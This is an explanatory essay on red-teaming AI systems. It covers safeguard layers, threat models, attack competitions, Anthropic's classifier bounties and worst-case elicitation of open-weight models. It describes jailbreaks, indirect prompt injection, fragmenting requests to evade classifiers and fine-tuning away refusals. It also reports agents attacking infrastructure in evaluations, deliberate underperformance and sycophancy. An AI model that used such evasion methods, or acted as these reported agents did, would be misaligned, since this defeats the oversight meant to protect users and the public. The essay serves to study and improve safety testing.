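# Red-teaming as a test of the worst-case risks of deployed AI systems

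## What red-teaming is and what it is asked to show

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before real adversaries do. With an AI system, this mostly means trying to get a model to produce something its developer has trained it to withhold, such as working malware, and recording the results. The term also covers tests of what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. These tests matter more now that companies let models run programs and use the web on their own.

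The name comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems, and the practice then spread through computer security.

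Researchers began red-teaming language models on a large scale in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind used one model to attack another. The attacking model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. The researchers had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after users goaded it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, paid 324 crowdworkers to talk an AI assistant into behaving badly. They let the workers judge what counted as harmful and collected 38,961 attacks.

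Within a year or so this was standard practice. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 50 outside experts who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and over 2,000 volunteers who attacked the largest language models at the DEF CON hacking conference that summer. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, since rescinded, that defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) objects that such a definition leaves nearly everything open, including which failures count, who should attack and with what resources. Majumdar and his co-authors complain instead that military red teams questioned a whole plan and its assumptions, while AI red teams mostly test a finished model.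 Both complaints seem fair, and two companies can truthfully say they have red-teamed a model even if they did very different things.

### The safeguards around a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, and a commercial model usually has several. Suppose a stranger opens an account with an AI company and asks for a program that will encrypt a hospital's files for ransom.

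Access limits apply before the stranger types anything, because they determine which model the account can reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. In an earlier account of its defences, Anthropic described exempting some users from its classifiers' restrictions after staff had checked their organisation's legitimacy and information security. The stranger has passed no such check and gets the general version.

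An input classifier then estimates whether the request is of a forbidden kind. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four bands: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Ransomware is prohibited. Dual-use requests are harder to judge, because security professionals hired to test a company's network write attack code, as criminals do. The professionals have authorisation, but the text of a request seldom proves it. Anthropic therefore also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The Decoder reported that when Fable 5's classifier blocked a request, the user saw a notification and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over.

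Suppose the stranger disguises the request as something innocent and the input classifier lets it through. The model may still refuse, because its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and much of the public discussion of AI safety failures concerns jailbreaks that overcome the model's own refusals. If the model does comply, an output classifier can still examine the answer and block it. This can catch requests that the input classifier missed, because the answer to a disguised question is often not disguised itself. Some developers also run classifiers on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. OpenAI added these classifiers for GPT-5.6.

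Account-level monitoring works more slowly. Automated systems and staff review past conversations for signs of misuse, and the company can restrict or ban the account. This layer exists partly because checks on single messages can't reliably catch a user who breaks a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this tactic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a progress report on the model GPT-6 Astra, describes as responses a stricter refusal policy for accounts that the company rates as higher risk and monitoring that covers more of those users' activity at once.

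Engineers call the arrangement defence in depth. If three layers each independently missed one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand would get through all three. But that independence is doubtful, because a disguise good enough to get past the input classifier may well get past the model too, and an attacker who knows about both will look for one that gets past both.

A report of a successful attack means little unless readers know which layers of protection the attack got past. When a researcher showed Anthropic examples of what looked like a jailbroken Fable 5, the company replied, according to SecurityWeek, that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off the separate safeguards, and that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in giving that answer, but its point about layers is right. The same point applies to companies, which may be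 tempted to present a model's refusal rate as if it described the whole system, or a result for the whole system as if it described the model.

### Average case and worst case

Most testing of AI systems measures the average case. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, the same for every model, and the score is the share the model gets right. OpenAI's developer guide *Red teaming* distinguishes ordinary evaluations, which measure whether a system behaves as intended, from red-teaming, which probes how it behaves under adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt its questions to the system it is testing.

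Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million of the requests that ordinary users send. If benchmarks of 10,000 requests were drawn from that same mix, about 99 per cent of them would contain no failures. That perfect score would be valid, and it is the right thing to know if the concern is people who come across a bad answer by accident.

An attacker can choose requests without regard to how common they are in ordinary use. If a model fails on one in a million requests, a script that sends a million random ones has roughly a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one failure, and random guessing is the least efficient method. An attacker who notices which refusals are weak and varies the requests that produced them needs far fewer tries. Once the attacker finds a request that works, they can send it again or post it on a forum. For everyone who has it, the relevant failure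 rate is the model's rate on that particular request, which could be close to 100 per cent.

A high attack success rate (here, the share of questions that draw an offensive reply) can reflect one weakness counted many thousands of times. Perez and his colleagues first had a model write questions for a chatbot without training it for the task, and 3.7 per cent of the questions drew offensive replies. They then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that got a bad reply, and the rate against the same chatbot rose above 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of the new questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacking model had found one weak spot and kept exploiting it.

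Ganguli and colleagues found that a safeguard that improved a model's average behavior did little against deliberate attacks. Earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that a model behaved much better if its developer put examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation in its prompt. But when crowdworkers attacked models prompted this way, those models were not significantly harder to break than models without the examples.

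Attackers would most like to have a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that extracts a single answer is of limited use to somebody whose plan has a dozen steps, because they would need a new one for each step. A universal jailbreak covers all the steps, and other people can use it for their own plans. This is why developers pay rewards for universal jailbreaks in particular. A search that finds none has covered only the attacks that testers tried, and Bengio and colleagues warn against taking an absence of findings to mean low risk.

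### Whose attack, and how much it adds

A worst-case test has to assume some limits on the attacker, because someone with unlimited time and a copy of the model's files can probably remove most safeguards. These limits come from a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and with what skill, access and budget. One threat model might describe a novice with a free account and one weekend, and another a criminal group with programmers, stolen accounts and six months. A safeguard that stops the novice may hardly slow the group down.

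A vague threat model can narrow the range of attacks that testers try. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from industry and DEF CON and found that broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that a broad aim would bring in a wide variety of attacks, but in at least one case, testers with limited time kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce and left the harder kinds alone.

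A successful attack also has to be useful to the attacker. Uplift is how much more harm someone can do with the model than with the tools already available, and it depends on the date as much as on the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been enormously useful to an attacker, but the same jailbreak and output would be useless today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. If each new model is compared only with what is already on the market, a series of small increases in potential harm can each look acceptable while the total grows. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem about models whose files anyone can download.

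Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them would get past the safeguards, and how much they could then do that they couldn't do before. According to The Decoder, Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust is probably impossible, so some residual risk should be expected. Reducing it further can also make a model less useful. The classifier that Anthropic tightened for Fable 5 also flagged harmless requests more often during everyday coding. A developer or regulator has to decide how much residual risk to accept, and for what benefit.

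### Three questions and the decisions they serve

Red-teaming is meant to establish what a model could do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it acts when nobody is prompting it to do harm. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a weak model with poor safeguards may be a minor problem, while a model that refuses every malicious user may still do harm on its own. OpenAI's preparation of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 involved all three questions.

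Tests of whether a model could do serious harm measure its capability, and many people would call them evaluations and keep the word red-teaming for attacks on safeguards. The approach is similar, however, because testers look for the most the model can do rather than its typical performance. OpenAI's highest danger level for cybersecurity, Critical, applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. Experts set Astra to work on a hardened web browser, and it built a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. This classification determines how strong the safeguards must be, both during development and before release.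 Inconclusive evidence can also lead companies to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Who gets the model, and in what form, depends on whether the safeguards hold. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the figure covers only the model's refusals, not the classifiers and monitoring around them. It is also an average over a fixed set of attacks, so it does not show how the model would respond to the worst attack a new attacker could devise. OpenAI judged the safeguards as a whole sufficient for release, but still planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced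 cybersecurity abilities at first.

The remaining question is how the model acts unprompted, which bears on how much freedom to give it, including inside the company building it. OpenAI had recent reason to test this, because AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten isolation and monitoring. It then built a "honeypot" test, a simulated setting with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never tried. OpenAI nonetheless released Astra with monitoring that can halt a task when the model seems to be exceeding its authority. Within a week of publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),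 it also expanded the section on limitations to state explicitly that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

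## How an exercise is designed and run

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a security company that hosts attack contests, ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The targets were agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as answer questions. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

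Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to get it to disclose somebody else's. Another sold insulin under a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and the attacker had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. How often such attacks succeed depends on both the agents and the choices that the organisers made beforehand. These choices are largely the same in every exercise. The organisers choose a threat model, a version of the system and the attackers, and they decide what the attackers can see and spend, what counts as success, who grades it and what goes into the report.

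### The threat model and the system

Attackers in the 2025 competition could talk to the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. On average, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 per cent of user sessions and indirect ones in 27.1 per cent. The same agents would have looked far safer if the organisers' threat model had covered only hostile users.

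A threat model can give attackers some advantages that real ones lack and deny them others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early round of Gray Swan's competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover both. But participants got only one turn, so they couldn't adjust to the agent's reply. The researchers call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, and that bound doesn't cover an attacker who can try again in the same conversation. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

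The organisers must also decide which version of the system to test. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that most exercises examine a model in isolation, although many of the harms people worry about depend on the software and services around it. When the aim is to test safeguards, CSET suggests also testing a version without them for comparison. Otherwise a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to do what the attacker wanted even without safeguards.

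Results also depend on the settings used in the test. Dziemian's team switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those that lacked it. This helps when ranking models but is less useful to a customer who runs the same model with reasoning switched on. Once the developer changes the model or its safeguards, the result applies to an older system.

### Four kinds of attacker

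Domain experts, such as biologists or professional hackers, can judge whether an answer would work, which most other attackers can't. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, experts explored their chosen risks in more detail than crowds did, usually with looser time limits. Experts tend to miss attacks that depend more on knowledge of the model than of the subject. A chemist, for example, may know which question is dangerous but not how to get it past a classifier. Experts are also scarce, so a small team may cover only what its members know.

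Professional jailbreakers have the opposite strengths. They know how safeguards fail and will work on one for days, but they may not notice that the recipe they extracted is wrong. Their skill also varies widely. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a model's score partly reflects whether those people took part and which model they chose to attack.

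Automated attackers are programs that propose a prompt, read the result, revise the prompt and repeat. They can keep searching for a long time, and a developer can rerun them on each new version, but they are less inventive than people. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks that their search program had found. An automated attacker can also get stuck on one weakness, as DeepMind's did in 2022 with the word "invisible".

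Two comparisons of people and programs seem to contradict each other. Nasr's team gave the same 29 scenarios to a search program and to over 500 people in a competition. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69 per cent, with up to 800 queries per scenario. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,674 users of a practice site called Crucible. Users who automated at least some of their attack solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6 per cent.

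Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Nasr's team scored the whole crowd as one attacker, so a single success among hundreds of people was enough. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best solved 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. Mulla's team scored each user separately, so every beginner's failure counted. Their method also favours automation somewhat, because it labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, which put somebody who gave up after three tries in the manual group. People who write attack scripts are also probably more skilled and more determined to begin with. Neither study shows that one kind of attacker can replace the other, and in some of Crucible's more creative challenges, people who succeeded by hand did so faster.

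Public competitions attract people with a range of languages and experience that a developer's own staff would struggle to match. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run with Singapore's government that tested for bias in nine countries and languages, and an American one, open to any adult resident, that enrolled 457 people. But most participants don't get far. On Crucible, the median user made 18 attempts, the most active made 37,698, and 41 per cent never solved anything. Participants short of time also favour easy attacks, so a hard but serious one may go untried even after a million attempts.

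### Access, independence and budget

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may have the model's files and observe its internal workings, see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or see only its final text. Ordinary customers usually get only the text. Testers with the same access may miss weaknesses that somebody with a stolen copy of the model would find, while testers with full access may find attacks that no customer could carry out. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails.

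Testers usually get access from the developer, which makes it hard for them to be independent. Kennedy's team tried to address several complaints about in-house testing: that testers know too much about what they are testing, that they use the developer's own categories of harm and leave out those that users might name, and that the teams are too alike. Competitions address some of this by hiding which model is which. In the round that Dziemian's team ran, each participant saw a different set of pseudonyms, so nobody could simply pick the most famous model. Still, AI companies helped sponsor both contests, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-authored the later paper, which tests models from all three. I would not call such a result compromised, but tests described as "external" vary in how independent they are of developers.

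The testers' independence depends on who pays them, who chooses them and who can stop them from publishing, as well as on whether they work outside the company.

The number of attempts allowed affects results just as strongly. After the 2025 competition, the organisers collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them. The models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of target behaviours when one attack was tried per behaviour, and most approached 100 per cent when ten were tried. Timing can also favour some models over others. OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. Prizes matter as well, because attackers paid by the number of systems they break have little reason to spend a week on the hardest one.

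### Success, grading and the report

The success rate in the 2025 competition depends on how success is counted. About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. The organisers' own measure, which they define by user session, averaged 12.7 per cent. Attackers got every model to show every target behaviour at least once, a rate of 100 per cent. On Crucible, 2 per cent of individual queries succeeded, but users eventually solved 49 per cent of the challenges they attempted. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition of success. A company that wants to look good can therefore report the lowest rate without saying anything false.

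Someone then has to decide whether each output meets the definition, and graders make mistakes in both directions. They may count an answer that looks harmful but is useless to an attacker, for example one that is full of laboratory terms but gets a crucial step wrong, and this makes the safeguard look worse than it is. They may also miss a useful answer because the attacker had the model write in code or collected the answer in innocent-looking pieces, which makes the safeguard look better than it is.

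*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, tries to avoid these errors. Graders first judge the request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the request look more malicious and a harmless one makes it look innocent. They then ask what the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, but with working code they only have to point it at a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a tool count the same as providing the tool in one reply. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

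Experts can't read every submission in a large competition, so Gray Swan used automated judges in 2025, with human experts available for appeals. Appeals probably correct unfair rejections more often than undeserved wins, since attackers have no reason to appeal against a win. Grading is easier when the harm is an action. In the later round, a program could usually check whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call. A model then scored, from 0 to 10, how well the agent's final message hid the attack from the user, and attacks needed a score above 7 to pass. The organisers took that threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it to the new data.

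A red-teaming report has to give readers enough detail to interpret the result. Feffer's team proposes a list of questions it should answer, covering the version tested, the threat model, the team, its access and resources, the criteria for success, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. Companies have good reasons to withhold working attacks, but those reasons rarely apply to the number of testers or the grading threshold. Without such details, readers can't tell whether "we found no serious failures" follows a year of testing or an afternoon.

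### Anthropic's classifier exercises

Anthropic published unusually full details of two exercises on its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters for a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained the filters on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a threat model in which a non-expert wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person can't check the model's answers and needs help with nearly every step, so the researchers looked for universal jailbreaks.

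Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype classifiers so strict that they would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for most users to accept. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers, through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. About 183 took an active part over two months. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak report, paying out $95,000 in total. The researchers' best estimate was that participants spent 4,720 hours on the exercise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and they reported this as "over 3,000".

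To win the full reward, a participant needed one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. For each question, the researchers built a rubric, a checklist of key information, from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. This gave them more feedback than a real attacker would get.

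None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries, so the finding that there were none depends partly on requiring all ten. The researchers reasonably reply that many of the passing answers weren't much use. The most successful attackers had mostly beaten the grader, either by rewording questions until they seemed innocuous or by producing answers so long that they picked up points for length. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions. The choice of questions also mattered, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest one and only four answered the hardest.

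One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, which relied on a deployment error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. That makes sense in a paper about classifiers, but a test of the whole system should count it as a break.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and let anyone try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day test would have made the classifiers look successful. Four entrants got through by the end of the week. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another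 was a borderline case. The four shared $55,000.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have patched them. The grader, a prompted version of Claude, made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent for one of the questions. Anthropic calculated that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun.

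Anthropic has since replaced these classifiers. Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that got past them. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments, and the other disguises the answer so that a filter reading it alone would miss the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that judges each answer together with the request. A check of the model's internal activations, which takes little computation, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a stronger classifier. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Anthropic says the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required, compared with 23.7 per cent for the earlier version. In 1,736 hours of attacks, with eight target questions, no participant found a universal jailbreak.

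Bounty participants found no jailbreak that got an intermediate version to answer all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. This finding, which Cunningham and colleagues mention only in a footnote, shows how much a failure to find jailbreaks can depend on who was attacking.

### The charge of "security theater"

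Feffer's team argues that red-teaming, as companies and governments present it in public, verges on "security theater", which reassures people more than it protects them. The team found that goals were vague, that companies followed no common standard for what they disclosed, and that only half of the cases reviewed included public examples of the harmful behaviour testers had found. A company can therefore announce that it has red-teamed a model, and a regulator can accept this, even if nobody has defined what would count as failure. The team accepts that red-teaming may work well in private, but objects to citing it as an answer to every safety concern.

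Fixed protocols address part of the criticism. Anthropic published its ten questions and half-detail threshold, so readers can dispute them. Keeping most of the protocol the same also let Cunningham's team compare successive systems. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, and found 0.019 per thousand queries for the old classifiers and 0.005 for the new system. The comparison is limited because the bounty terms and questions changed along the way and the final figure rests on one vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. At the intermediate version's rate, that many queries would have produced only 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is weak evidence that the final system is better than that version.

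Outside testers can look for harms that the developer didn't think of, and they have less reason to want the test to find nothing. Kennedy's team argues for public exercises run with governments, partly so that companies don't set the agenda alone. In the 2025 agent competition, the British and American government institutes coordinated the judging.

But the developer usually still decides which system outsiders may test, when, and how much the public learns. After the later Gray Swan round, the two government institutes received the full data, and each company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on a single family of open models. There are sound security reasons for limiting what is released, but most readers then have to trust the organisers' account. CSET adds that people often treat a red-teaming result as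 a guarantee, when it only shows how a system performed at one time under particular conditions, and better protocols won't stop people from misreading it this way.

A good protocol also doesn't oblige anyone to act on the findings. A company could publish its full method, invite independent experts, learn that its safeguards fail, and still release the model. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" when an organisation has no process for turning findings into fixes and checking that the fixes work.

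## Testing with the safeguards removed

The result of a red-teaming exercise depends heavily on who attacked and for how long. Testers can avoid much of this problem by assuming the attack succeeded, removing the safeguards, and measuring how much harm the model could help someone do.

Refusals, classifiers and account bans can only reduce what a user gets from a model. A jailbreak undoes that reduction but adds nothing to the model's knowledge or skill, so no jailbreak can extract more than the model could provide with its safeguards removed. If a model without safeguards can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the quality of its classifiers matters little for that threat. If it can help, preventing that misuse depends entirely on the safeguards, and misjudging their strength could be very dangerous.

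Nobody can measure this bound directly. A test score shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and someone with more skill or money might get more. That is why people at OpenAI could describe the same experiment in apparently opposite ways. Eric Wallace, a researcher there, told Infosecurity Magazine that it estimated a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says its cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds on the model's capability. Both descriptions make sense if the testers were stronger than any likely attacker, because the scores would then understate the model's full ability but still be at least as high as any a real attacker would reach.

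### Getting the most out of a model

Researchers call this work elicitation. It usually starts by removing the model's refusals, because a test that counts refusals as wrong answers understates what the model can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without damage to its general abilities. Developers call such a version of a model "helpful-only".

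Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more skilled at a harmful task, but an attacker with money might try to improve its skill. Testers therefore also fine-tune the model, training it further on material chosen for that task, such as laboratory protocols or hacking puzzles.

A model that can search the web, run programs and try again after a failure can often do more than one that answers from memory. How many tries testers should allow depends on the threat model. Wallace's team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably couldn't.

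Weak elicitation makes the bound too low, which is dangerous because the developer may conclude that the safeguards hardly matter. The error can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In that work, differences in elicitation changed the results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did. A careless test of a new model could therefore produce a lower score than a careful test of its predecessor. A model might also underperform on purpose. Even a thorough test goes out of date, since people keep building better tools for existing models.

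### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Before the release, Wallace's team tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

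For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and internal biology datasets. They also gave it laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors, because it lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into software to find a hidden string of text. The model had a browser and a terminal with standard hacking tools, and the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

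They then compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

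In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of experts at debugging protocols. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though at least one of the others came close on most tests.

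In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. On OpenAI's simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with hacking itself. The researchers tried several other elicitation methods, and none added more than four percentage points.

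OpenAI gave the malicious training only to its own model, so the comparison understates what other open-weight models could do in an attacker's hands. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little. The estimate of what gpt-oss itself could do is less certain. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their tools were simple. An attacker might also restore dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The researchers found some evidence that this wouldn't help much. A comparable model, o4-mini, was trained without the same reduction in biology data and did no better on biology tests than they would have expected from gpt-oss.

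OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after the malicious training, and the study contributed to the decision to release it. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. Some of these improved the elicitation, for example by adding training data closer to the protocol-debugging test. When METR asked what scores would have counted as High, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. Readers can therefore see that the retrained model mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model came to High.

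The cybersecurity findings, at least, are now badly out of date as a guide to open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. It also differed from the networks OpenAI used, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a year earlier no model in OpenAI's study could complete a simulated network without hints, even after training for the purpose. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since released Kimi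 K3's weights, and a team that fine-tuned the model for attacks might get further than the institutes did.

### Why this test is decisive for open weights

A company that runs its own model can put classifiers around it, ban abusive accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. When a model's weights are open, users can run it on their own machines, switch off any classifier that comes with it and train away its refusals. An article on an independent evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, *Kimi K2.5*, reports that one red-teamer cut its refusal rate from 100 per cent to 5 per cent in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing, and that the model kept its core abilities.

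Most users would never remove a model's safeguards themselves, but a skilled team can do it and publish the result for them to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), thousands of open-weight language models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. The threat model for an open release therefore has to combine the skill of the best team likely to modify the model with the intentions of everyone who might use it afterwards.

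Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The developers of these safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more, but Casper and colleagues find that even the best fail within several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Even resisting thousands of steps might not help much, since an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to withstand fine-tuning better, at least for biology, but a model trained this way can still answer questions about biological threats if the user supplies a textbook or a scientific paper.

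A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper's team wrote. Attackers can also practise unobserved on copies of an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they may find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

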